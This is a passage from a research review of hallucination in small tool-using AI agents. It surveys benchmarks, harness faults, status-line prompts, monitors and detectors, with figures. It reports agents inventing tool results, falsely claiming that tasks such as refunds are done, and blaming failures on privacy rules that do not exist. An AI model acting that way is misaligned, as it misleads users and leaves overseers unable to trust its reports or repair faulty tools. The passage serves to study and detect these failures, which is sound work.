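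This method reduced the rate of invented packages to zero in all five models tested, including DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and added at most 0.3 seconds per response. The guarantee is stronger than training has achieved, but it ensures only that each package name is on the list.

A made-up example for the warehouse shows the difference. Suppose the model gives the code LDS-01 a probability of 60%, LEEDS-1 35%, W03 3% and W07, the correct code, 2%. If the software allows only the W codes, it divides each remaining probability by their sum:

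p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), where u runs over the allowed values

W03 now has a probability of 0.03/0.05 = 60%, and W07 has 40%, so the agent is more likely to query the wrong warehouse than the right one. The model had given the two valid codes only 5% between them, a sign that it had no reliable answer, but the finished call doesn't show this. Without the restriction, the agent would probably have written LDS-01, and a database error could have exposed the problem. If the agent queries W03 instead, the database returns a correct count for the wrong warehouse. *The Constraint Tax* found the same shift in small models, from broken outputs to well-formed ones with wrong content.

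The restriction works much better when the list also includes the meaning of each code. If the prompt lists W07 as Leeds, the model can copy the right code, and the restriction is needed only to catch slips. The list could also include a value such as "unknown", which the harness would turn into a question to the user, though the model would still have to choose it over a plausible code.

For packages, the list itself may be unsafe. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months. A list copied from a public registry would include any of these that an attacker had registered, so an organisation is better protected by a list of packages it has reviewed. Liu and colleagues' method works with either kind of list.

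### Training small models to select tools

Developers can also train a small model for tool selection alone. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) applies this approach to Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training collection contains 1,419 tools, too many to describe in one prompt. The model first splits the user's request into steps. For each step, an ordinary keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools, and the model picks one.

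The models first learned from examples written by Llama 4 Maverick, a model of about 400 billion parameters, and then from reinforcement learning. The reward for a plan combines two numbers. Precision is the share of steps whose search finds a needed tool that no earlier step has found. Recall is

(1/N) · Σ 1/ρ

where N is the number of needed tools and ρ is the position at which the search ranks each tool it finds. Suppose a request needs two tools, and the model writes three steps. One step finds a needed tool in first place, one finds the other in fourth place, and the third finds neither. Precision is 2/3 and recall is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. The reward is their harmonic mean, about 0.65. When the model picks a tool, it earns 1 for the right one and 0 for any other.

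On each of 2,124 test requests, a model succeeded only if it selected exactly the right set of tools. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 20.5% of them. It reached 36.2% after learning from the examples written by the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, and 41.5% after reinforcement learning. The trained 4- and 1.7-billion-parameter models reached 40.3% and 37.6%. All three trained models beat Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 30.6% in the best of four set-ups, with prompts but no extra training.

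Much of the skill carried over to tools outside the training data. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama 4 Maverick by 5 to 21 points on three of four other collections. On the fourth, TaskBench, Maverick scored 80.6% and the small model 72.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that splitting up a request takes some knowledge of the field, which the small model had learned only for its training tools.

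An agent that picks the wrong set of tools for more than half of complex requests still needs checks. The training also leaves out two of the choices that cause hallucinations. The model never fills in arguments, so it gets no practice in leaving a missing value blank. Every training request has at least one suitable tool, and the model gets no reward for choosing none, so it may learn to pick the closest tool when nothing fits. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) addresses the problem of choosing a tool when none fits by training small models both with and without examples of declining.

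## Reporting results that no tool returned

A small model can choose the right tool and still report a figure that no tool returned. This can happen when the harness never runs the call or when the tool returns nothing usable.

### Answers without a tool call

Gurram measured how often agents report results when no tool has run. The study gave 13 agents tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Four agents ran on open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and nine on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A simple rule counted a run as fabricated if the agent had received no tool output but its answer stated a result or a completed action. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the runs with no tool call. The rule missed about 30% of the cases GPT-4.1-mini flagged, so the rule's figures are lower bounds.

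| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated (rule) | Fabricated (judge) | Fabricated among runs with no call (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% | 26.0% | 67% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | none |

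Larger models did not always fabricate less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model never fabricated a result, while the version twice its size did so in at least a sixth of its runs. Across all 13 agents, those that skipped the tool call more often also tended to fabricate more often (a rank correlation of 0.88). The models also differed in how often they invented a result after skipping the call. Qwen2.5-3B skipped it in 30% of its runs but invented a result in only about a quarter of those.

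Much of the problem came from the harness. The model wrote a line beginning "Action:" to call a tool and one beginning "Final Answer:" to finish. The harness should have stopped the model after the action, run the tool and returned the output. Instead, it let the model keep writing, and it checked for a final answer before checking for an action. If a model called a weather tool for Mumbai and then added a final answer with a temperature, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. In 462 of the 469 runs in which the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models called no tool, the model had written both lines in the same response. Once the call is in the context, a result is a likely continuation, much as in self-delusion.

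Gurram no longer has the step-by-step logs for the open models, so no one can count how often the fault affected them. In the only direct comparison, Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, where the model writes calls in a dedicated format that the software separates from ordinary text. With native function calling, it could have fabricated results without a call in at most 6.5% of runs. Gurram also suggests repairing the fault by cutting off the model's output after an action and by rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness has not run.

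Models can still skip tool calls when given a better interface. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested models with native function calling on 750 questions that each required a tool. Llama 3.1 8B skipped the call on 21% of them, Qwen3.5 9B on 26% and Qwen2.5 7B on 29%, compared with 12% for Grok-4.3, the best of the large models. A model that skips a call may decline to answer rather than fabricate a result. But GLM-4 9B, which made no valid call on any question, still named a tool as its source in several answers and gave plausible values.

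Large models do this too when they lose access to their tools. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AgentAM*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 to predict how laser settings affect 3D-printed metal. They then removed its tools but kept the instructions to use them. In 80% of 725 runs, the model wrote a tool call as ordinary text, and in 17.5% it also invented a result and reported it. It never mentioned that it had no tools. A different prompt instructed it to admit when no predictive model was available. It did so in 80% of its answers to requests for predictions, but most of those answers still gave estimates.

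### Checking what the agent did

Most of Gurram's simulated tools always return the same output for the same arguments, so a program called the validator can work out the correct output for each task. It checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, whether any booking or order went through as requested, and whether the values in the answer match the correct output. When Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls, the simulator reproduced every output.

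The benchmark's reference answers could not support such a check because they described tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving results. An earlier scoring method accepted an answer if it shared certain words with the reference, so an answer with the right city and an invented temperature would pass. It scored Gemini-2.0-Flash at 63.4% on 306 runs. The validator scored the same runs at 5.6%, because the model had run no tool in 94% of them.

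People who saw only the references also accepted invented results. Three annotators labelled 100 runs, and their majority disagreed with the validator on 18 of the 85 runs it could check. The correct tool outputs supported the validator in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result.

The benchmark's stored lists of correct tool calls were also unreliable. They contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, for example by naming a different product. Gurram therefore derived the correct calls from the requests. Using the stored lists would have lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. Anyone who builds a similar check for a small agent should also test its list of correct calls.

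### One wrong argument

An agent that calls its tool can still report a wrong result if an argument is wrong. To measure the effect, Gurram ran the same tasks twice on seven of the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models. In the second run, the harness replaced one argument of the first call with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester for London. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs. In the 376 pairs where every call in the altered run was valid and at least one of those calls ran, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

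After the change, the agents failed 286 of the 516 tasks they had previously completed correctly. In 157 of those failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. A warehouse agent that queries the wrong depot faces the same problem.

With three language models as judges, the increase on the same pairs was only 2.5 points, because the judges marked most answers wrong in both runs. The test also makes agents that fabricate look better than they are. Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate barely changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%, because it seldom made a call that the harness could alter. An earlier version of the study interpreted this as the model rejecting 95% of the wrong arguments, a claim that Gurram has withdrawn. This comparison did not include the open models, so the size of the effect in small models is unknown.

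### When the tool returns nothing usable

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tests what a model reports after its tool fails. Its 1,024 test items cover 16 made-up business systems, such as banking, flights and stock control. Each item requires an exact value that only a tool can supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool and returns the same unusable output however often the model retries. The main analysis uses 688 items, excluding those that require something the tool was never meant to provide.

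A second model gives each response one of four labels. Suppose the warehouse database reports success but returns "#Zx!!" as the number of kettles. An honest report says that the value was unreadable. An unfaithful refusal gives a false reason, such as that the agent has no access to stock levels. A hedged response gives a value with a warning. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, whether the model invents a number or repeats "#Zx!!" as if it were the count. The dishonest rate combines fabrications and unfaithful refusals.

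The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size is undisclosed, a typical business prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's value. It responded dishonestly to 97 of the 688 items (14.1%). The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool output signalled the failure.

| What the tool returned | Status in the output | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0% |
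| Timeout | Error | 0% |
| Output cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| Empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| Output without the necessary field | Success | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | Success | 23.3% |
| The marker "[REDACTED]" | Success | 45.3% |

When nothing signalled the failure, the average rate was about 19%. It was highest when the tool's output contained something else in place of the value. Some of those responses may have done little harm, because a user told that a balance is "[REDACTED]" can see that something is wrong. The published rates do not separate such cases from invented numbers.

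Removing the instruction to rely on the tool's value lowered the dishonest rate, but only to 10.2%. The prompts supplied with three popular agent frameworks produced rates from 12.1% (smolagents) to 24.7% (CrewAI), though the researchers tested CrewAI with a simpler procedure. They also read the prompts of nine frameworks, and none included instructions for handling a tool failure.

They also ran three other models on the same items. Compared with the neutral prompt, the business prompt raised fabrication by 17.5 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 points in gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 points in gpt-oss-120b. The paper reports that absolute rates were higher in the smaller models but does not list those rates. Even gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, is larger than the models that usually run on a laptop, and Google has not disclosed Flash-Lite's size. The results suggest that smaller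 models fabricate more after a failure, but they include no rate for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### A required status line

The most effective remedy was an addition to the prompt that requires the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. The model must choose FAILED if the tool returned an error, an empty result, a redacted marker, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape. With this addition, Gemini 2.5 Flash's dishonest rate fell from 14.1% (97 responses) to 0.87% (six responses). Ninety-two items improved and one got worse.

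Telling the model to verify the tool output helped less. The rate was 6.5% when the researchers added this instruction to the prompt and 4.5% when they used it to replace the instruction to rely on the tool's value. They conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering, which the FAILED status provides. Their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of that alternative, because the status prompt also lists the kinds of failure to look for and makes the model commit to a judgement before it writes the answer.

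The line worked less well with the framework prompts. The dishonest rate with CrewAI fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on eight business systems held out for testing. On the full set of systems, it fell from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

A harness can also read the line automatically. When the model declared FAILED, the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time. When it omitted the line, it fabricated in nearly half of cases, so a harness could treat a missing line as a warning. Missing lines may matter more for small models, which often break required formats. No one has tested how reliably small models produce the line.

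The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the main model, and language models tend to favour outputs like their own. One annotator checked the judge's labels on 30 responses. Agreement was 94% on the items in the main analysis, but the sample was small. The judge was least reliable on the items excluded from the main analysis, where the annotator rejected all ten of the judge's "unfaithful refusal" labels. A bias shared by every condition could affect the exact rates, but it would not easily explain a drop from 97 dishonest responses to six.

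### The risk of false alarms

Every tool in this benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The results therefore cannot show whether the line makes a model reject good tool output.

Even a low rate of false alarms could outweigh the benefit. Suppose 2% of an agent's tool calls fail, with the same mix of failure types as in the benchmark. The line would then prevent a dishonest answer on about 0.26% of all calls (0.02 × 13.2%). If it also made the model report failure on 1% of the calls that worked, the user would lose a good answer on 0.98% of all calls, nearly four times as many. The line could still be worth using where a false stock figure triggers a large order, but a developer would need to measure both rates.

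Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on multi-step tasks with working tools. None of the models was identified as small. The agents treated the tool output as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value and 26.8% of those with no planted fault. Some of the reports in this last group were justified because the simulated systems produced errors of their own, such as failed logins.

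An instruction to check each result did not make the agents detect more faults, but Kraishan tested it only on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The hidden faults were also harder to detect than a null or a redacted marker, since a number had changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list was missing one item. A status line would probably not help with such faults either, because if the database returns 19 instead of 14, nothing in the output shows that the call failed and the model should write FAILED.

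Developers could also change the tools instead of the model. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the main model always reported server errors and timeouts honestly, so the researchers suggest converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones. For example, a harness that receives a null for a stock count could return an error message instead. The researchers have not tested this, but it requires only ordinary code and a rule for what a valid count looks like.

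### Faults in longer tasks

In longer tasks, an agent may be dishonest even after it receives an error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents real files, databases and a local web server, then introduced nine types of fault. In each of the 30 tasks, an agent could recover by getting the data with a different tool. The table gives the outcomes of 525 runs per agent.

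| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

The small model had the highest fabrication rate, but its most common outcome was to fail without fabricating an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered far more often than Llama 3.1 70B but fabricated at about the same rate, so the ability to recover does not by itself prevent false answers.

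The four agents fabricated most often when a tool returned only part of its data and reported success, doing so in 38% of runs on average. One agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as a fabrication because the answer is wrong, even though the figure is grounded in the tool output. Their rates therefore include correct sums over incomplete data as well as invented values.

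The agents also fabricated in about 15% of runs after a timeout or being denied access, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash never did so after an explicit error. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. An agent that tries another approach after an error has more chances to go wrong, and any wrong value in its final answer counts as a fabrication. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication by 8.3 points.

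### Empty results and invented rules

An empty result can be a failure or a correct answer. If a database returns no orders for a customer, the customer may not have placed any. This makes fabrication hard to count. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) illustrates the problem with 12 simulated business tools that reported success but returned an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code or a record with only its identifier. Llama 3.1 8B presented such output as a real result in 74.6% of valid runs, compared with 50.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 55.0% for GPT-4o.

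The small model's rate of 74.6% is not comparable with the 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Singh excluded 57 of the small model's 120 runs, in which the agent got stuck in a loop or wrote an invalid call, so the 74.6% represents 47 of the remaining 63 runs, or 39% of the total. The scoring also depended on fine differences in wording. It counted a statement that no profile data was available as a fabrication, but a statement that the agent was unable to retrieve the profile as honest.

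When an agent has searched for the wrong thing, an empty result doesn't mean that the data doesn't exist. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs in which a real online service returned no rows because it had silently failed to match the agent's request. In 41% of cases, the agent told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Eleven agents tried a different search value, but none recovered the data. One of them searched for "engineering" twice, removed the filter and received more than 42 million rows, then tried "technology".

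An agent can also blame the failure on a rule that does not exist. This happened in one of Singh's 396 valid runs with a neutral prompt, and in 15 of 380 when the prompt also told the agents to prioritise privacy and not share confidential information. Two of the 15 came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had given no such refusal with the neutral prompt. Nine concerned medical records. In one, the agent cited privacy protocols for withholding a patient's allergy history, although the tool had returned nothing useful.

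Singh classes these refusals as unfaithful because no rule covered the records. A model that has just been told not to share confidential information could reasonably think that a medical record qualifies, so these refusals are less clearly unfaithful than an invented balance. The explanation is still misleading, because an operator who reads it would think a privacy rule had been applied and see no reason to repair the tool. Only one of the 97 dishonest responses under the business prompt in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* was a refusal of this kind.

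### Claiming that a task is finished

An agent asked to perform an action, such as issuing a refund, may falsely report that it has done so. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. The study used 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation in which a program compares the final database with what the task required. Eight large models failed 1,730 of these runs, and in 36% of the failures the agent's last message claimed success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

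False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Independent checks may discourage false claims, but Advani had only one such setting and cannot rule out that other differences between the tasks explain the gap.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so false claims of success can be counted without interpreting the agents' messages. Agents recorded success in 76% of failed runs, excluding runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that never recorded a failure. In the runs falsely recorded as successes, agents typically read data several times but changed nothing, which is much like answering a stock question without querying the database.

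Other language models were poor at spotting these claims. Advani had five of them judge tau2-bench runs and measured how often they rated a false success more suspicious than a real one, which guessing would do half the time. The best judge scored 58% when it saw the whole run and 64% without the agent's closing message. The judges tended to treat confident wording as a sign that the agent had finished the task. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 83%. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%, though half of the classifier's alarms would be false.

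Advani identified the false successes in tau2-bench partly by phrases such as "successfully", so the classifier may have learned the same phrases. The AppWorld results reduce this concern, because a classifier that saw only the sequence of actions reached 95% there. The study included no model identified as small, so it supports the method of checking more than any estimate of how often small agents falsely claim success.

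### Blocking unsupported answers

A harness can also inspect an answer before the user sees it. Gurram tested a monitor that makes an agent abstain after its second tool error, or if its answer contains a number that appears in no tool output. Withholding answers always reduces the number of wrong ones, so the fair comparison is with withholding the same share at random. If a share e of answers is wrong and the harness lets through a share c at random, the expected share of tasks with a wrong answer is

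e · c

For Qwen2.5-7B, 55.3% of answers were wrong without the monitor. The monitor let through 44.7% of answers and reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer to 31.3%. Letting through the same share at random would have reduced it to 0.553 × 0.447, or 24.7%. The monitor also did no better than chance on Qwen2.5-14B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

These results for the open models are weak evidence because they rely on the same text matching that had scored Gemini-2.0-Flash at 63.4%. However, the validator's result for GPT-4o-mini is consistent with them. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks. The agent without a monitor had got 100 of these wrong, compared with about 130 expected in a random selection of the same size. The number check wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. It also could not detect a fabrication when no tool had run, because there was no output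 to compare.

Kaynar and colleagues got better results with a more careful check. Their code rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output, but it first recalculates totals and averages so that it does not reject a correct sum. The agent can revise a rejected answer once. This check and a larger model that supervised the agent's steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, together raised the average share of correct runs from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version used the larger model to detect fabricated answers. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The supervising model also adds cost, and running it on a remote service makes a local agent less private.

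Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani use a narrower rule that blocks any answer containing a written-out tool call or a predicted measurement if no tool has returned a usable result in that turn. The rule blocked all 612 answers with fake tool calls and none of the 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool. It did much worse when a neutral prompt led Claude Opus 4.5 to give predictions without fake calls. Even an expanded version caught only 62% of those.

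The researchers also removed one cause of hallucination by adding missing information to the tool output. When a user asked for settings outside the allowed range, the tool adjusted them but did not return the range, and the model stated a wrong range in 8 of 50 answers. After they added the range, all 50 answers gave it correctly.

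## How hallucination in agents is measured and detected

Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 25.9% of runs when Kaynar and colleagues gave it faulty tools, and in 74.6% of valid runs in Singh's test. In ToolFailBench, Soni reports a fabrication rate of 1.6% for the same model. The studies used different tasks, defined fabrication differently and divided by different totals. To measure hallucination in an agent, a researcher has to choose which part of the run to label, what to compare it with, and how to score a run in which the agent gives no answer.

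### Which part of a run to label

Suppose the warehouse agent guesses the code LDS-01, which belongs to a depot for returned goods. The database returns 9, and the agent reports that Leeds has 9 kettles and that more arrive on Thursday. Comparing the final answer with the true stock of 14 shows that it is wrong but not why. Checking each span (a stretch of words in the answer) against the tool output flags only the words about Thursday, because the tool did return the 9. Checking each step finds the guessed code in the first call.

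The best unit for measuring hallucination depends on the use. A harness deciding whether to show an answer needs a verdict on the whole answer, while one that deletes unsupported sentences needs to know which spans are unsupported. A developer who wants to repair the agent needs to know which step went wrong. The unit also changes the measured hallucination rate. An agent that is wrong on 2% of its steps can have at least one wrong step in 45% of its 30-step runs.

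### What to compare it with

When tools are simulated, a program can compute the correct output, as Gurram's validator does. This is the most reliable source of truth, but it covers only values that a program can compute and recognise in the answer. Recognising them also introduces errors. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same saved Qwen3-8B answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems with three rules for finding the final number. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4% depending on the rule.

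People can label what a program cannot, provided they see the tool outputs. Many studies use another language model as the judge because it is cheap and can recognise a correct value in different words. But a judge makes errors of its own. If a share p of the answers contain hallucinations, and the judge catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the sound answers, the measured rate is

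m = s · p + f · (1 − p)

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a true hallucination rate of 40% appears as 38%, but a true rate of 5% appears as 13.5%, so the judge's false alarms matter most for agents that rarely hallucinate. The same errors shrink a true gap of 10 points between two agents to 7.

A judge also needs to know what the tool provides. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 336 of the 1,024 items ask for something the tool does not provide. A refusal that gives this reason is accurate, but the judge had no description of the tool and labelled such refusals unfaithful. On the remaining items, unfaithful refusals made up at most 1.74% of responses. The researchers expect that giving judges this information would also change published rates of excessive refusal.

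### Marking the unsupported words

In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) study the answer an agent writes after its tool returns a result. They use five labels, shown here with made-up answers from the warehouse agent after the tool returns 14 for Leeds.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer is faithful and complete | "Leeds has 14 kettles." |
| Answer mismatch | It contradicts the tool output | "Leeds has 41 kettles." |
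| Overgeneration | It adds something the output does not support | "Leeds has 14, and more arrive on Thursday." |
| Missing tool | It claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform | "Leeds has 14. I can reserve them for you." |
| Undergeneration | It omits something the user needed | The tool also returned York's stock, which the user wanted, but the answer covers only Leeds |

The dataset has 48,741 samples, 37,135 for training detectors and 11,606 for testing them. The researchers created most of the errors by editing correct conversations from an existing collection. To make a contradiction, for example, they changed a value in the tool output but not in the answer. Because they made these edits themselves, they knew which words were wrong without asking an annotator.

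Edits of this kind can leave clues unrelated to truth. In an early version, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have learned to spot that phrase instead of checking the list of tools. Answers with unsupported additions were also longer than correct ones, and answers with omissions were shorter. The researchers reworded the endings and added correct answers with the same phrases and lengths.

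To see which errors models make on their own, Ivanov and colleagues had four open models answer questions after a tool returned its output. Three were small (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 2B and Qwen3.5 4B), and the fourth, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, has about 26 billion parameters. Among the responses labelled as hallucinated, 32.7% left something out, 29.8% added unsupported content, 23.3% claimed an ability the model had no tool for, and 14.2% contradicted the tool output.

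An omission can mislead a user but adds no false content, so many definitions of hallucination would exclude it. Of the remaining errors, 44% are unsupported additions, 35% are claimed abilities and 21% are contradictions. A harness that only compares numbers with the tool output would therefore miss many of these errors.

The researchers labelled 2,155 of 9,163 responses as hallucinated, or 23.5%, but this is not a reliable rate. Two language models judged every response. GPT-4o then reviewed all the responses that both had flagged, but only a random 15% of those on which they disagreed. The paper does not say how many hallucinations came from each group. If GPT-4o confirmed A cases in the first group and S in the sample, a better estimate of the total would be

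A + S/0.15

If the judges disagreed on 2,000 responses and GPT-4o found 150 hallucinations in the 300 it reviewed, the other 1,700 would likely contain about 850 more, which would raise the hallucination rate from 23.5% to 33%. The published total also combines all four models, so it does not give the rate for the three small ones.

### A small model as a detector

Ivanov and colleagues also trained detectors to mark the false spans. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged text that is wrong) with recall (the share of wrong text that is flagged) and is 100 for a perfect detector. The table's span scores are averages over three error types, and its whole-response scores also include correct answers in the average. The table leaves out omissions, which have no span to mark.

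| Detector | Span F1 | Whole-response F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, trained on ToolHACE | 76.1 | 93.4 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on RAGTruth | 44.3 | 72.0 |

A trained model with 2 billion parameters beat all three prompted models at finding the false words, and it is small enough to run on the same laptop as the agent. The same model scored 35 points lower on spans when it was trained on RAGTruth, even though that dataset covers a problem that seems similar, errors in answers based on supplied text.

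The paper states that adding worked examples to the prompt sharply reduced the large models' span scores, but its results table shows only small changes, between +0.3 and −2.0 points.

A more important limitation is that the span score covers only responses whose error type the detector identified correctly, so a hallucination it misses entirely does not lower the score. In what appears to be a test on Russian text, the 2-billion-parameter detector's span F1 fell only from 79.0 to 73.8, while its whole-response F1 fell from 95.4 to 46.6. The main results also include no separate score for errors that models made on their own, and a detector trained on edited examples may do worse on these.

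### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, ask models to read a finished run, decide whether it contains a hallucination and name the step where it began. Their 693 runs average 7.6 steps and come from seven agent systems, mostly built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would lead to the right answer:

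t\* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y\* and y(τₜ) = y\* }

Here y(τ) is the run's answer, y\* is the correct answer, and y(τₜ) is the answer the agent would have given if step t had been right. In the warehouse run, replacing LDS-01 with W07 leads to the answer 14, so the first call is the responsible step.

By this definition, any run with a wrong final answer contains a hallucination, even if the mistake was in arithmetic. Before they discussed their differences, the annotators agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a run contained a hallucination. They agreed on which step was responsible in only 77.9%, although they had the correct answer and suggestions from language models to check.

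The table gives the results for five detectors. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the accuracy and average recall in the paper.

| Detector | Hallucinated runs caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 52% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 29% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 24% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 6% | 1.6% |

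Random guessing picks the correct step in 8.7% of hallucinated runs, so two of the three small models did worse than chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored so low because it classified nearly every run as sound and seldom picked a step. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best step score, but it also flagged about half of the sound runs. Those false alarms did not lower its step score, which covers only hallucinated runs.

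Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. On average, the five proprietary models located 11.6% of them, compared with 7.2% for random guessing and 3.9% for Qwen3 8B. The paper's introduction gives 11.6% as the best model's score, but its table gives that model 14.6%. Errors were also harder to locate in longer runs. GPT-5 named the correct step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

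Liu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by removing every run on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B all agreed, then tested those same four models on the rest. The scores therefore describe difficult cases, and the proportion of runs that contain hallucinations (443 of 693) does not show how often agents hallucinate. The benchmark tests small models only as detectors. Their results suggest that an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model should not rely on the same model to review its runs.

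### Testing one decision at a time

Two runs of the same agent can diverge after a single step, which makes models hard to compare. In MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by stopping a recorded run just before a point where an agent is likely to hallucinate. They give each model the same instructions, history and latest observation, and ask for the next action. An action is hallucinated if it is unfaithful to any of these inputs. A model judge, o4-mini, gives a faithful action 2 points, an incomplete one 1 and a hallucinated one 0. The hallucination rate is the share of actions that score 0.

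Qwen2.5 7B had a hallucination rate of 41.6%, compared with 33.4% for Qwen2.5 72B and 33.9% for GPT-4o. The 7B model hallucinated most often when the goal was impossible (55.7%) or when the page had not changed as expected after an action (55.1%). It was never misled by pop-up messages. The researchers deliberately chose risky moments to test, so these rates are much higher than a rate per ordinary step would be. The test also ends after one action, so it cannot show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake.

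The judge's labels matched human labels on 75.6% of a sample of 160 actions. When the researchers ran the judge again with random sampling, it matched its own earlier labels only 82% to 85% of the time. Small differences between models on this benchmark are therefore uncertain.

ToolFailBench covers a short exchange from the decision to call a tool to the final answer. In each of its 750 tool questions, the tool returns a value that differs from the one a model probably remembers, such as an unexpected share price. A model that answers with the remembered value has ignored the tool. Another 250 control questions offer the same tools but can be answered without them.

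A simple program and two language models label each response, and the majority label is used. Their agreement was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the program's labels alone, models used their tools properly on an average of 71% of the tool questions, compared with 75% by the majority labels. The program's figure was lower partly because it rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

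| Model | Used the tool properly | Ignored the result | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 70.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 11.2% | 77.7% |

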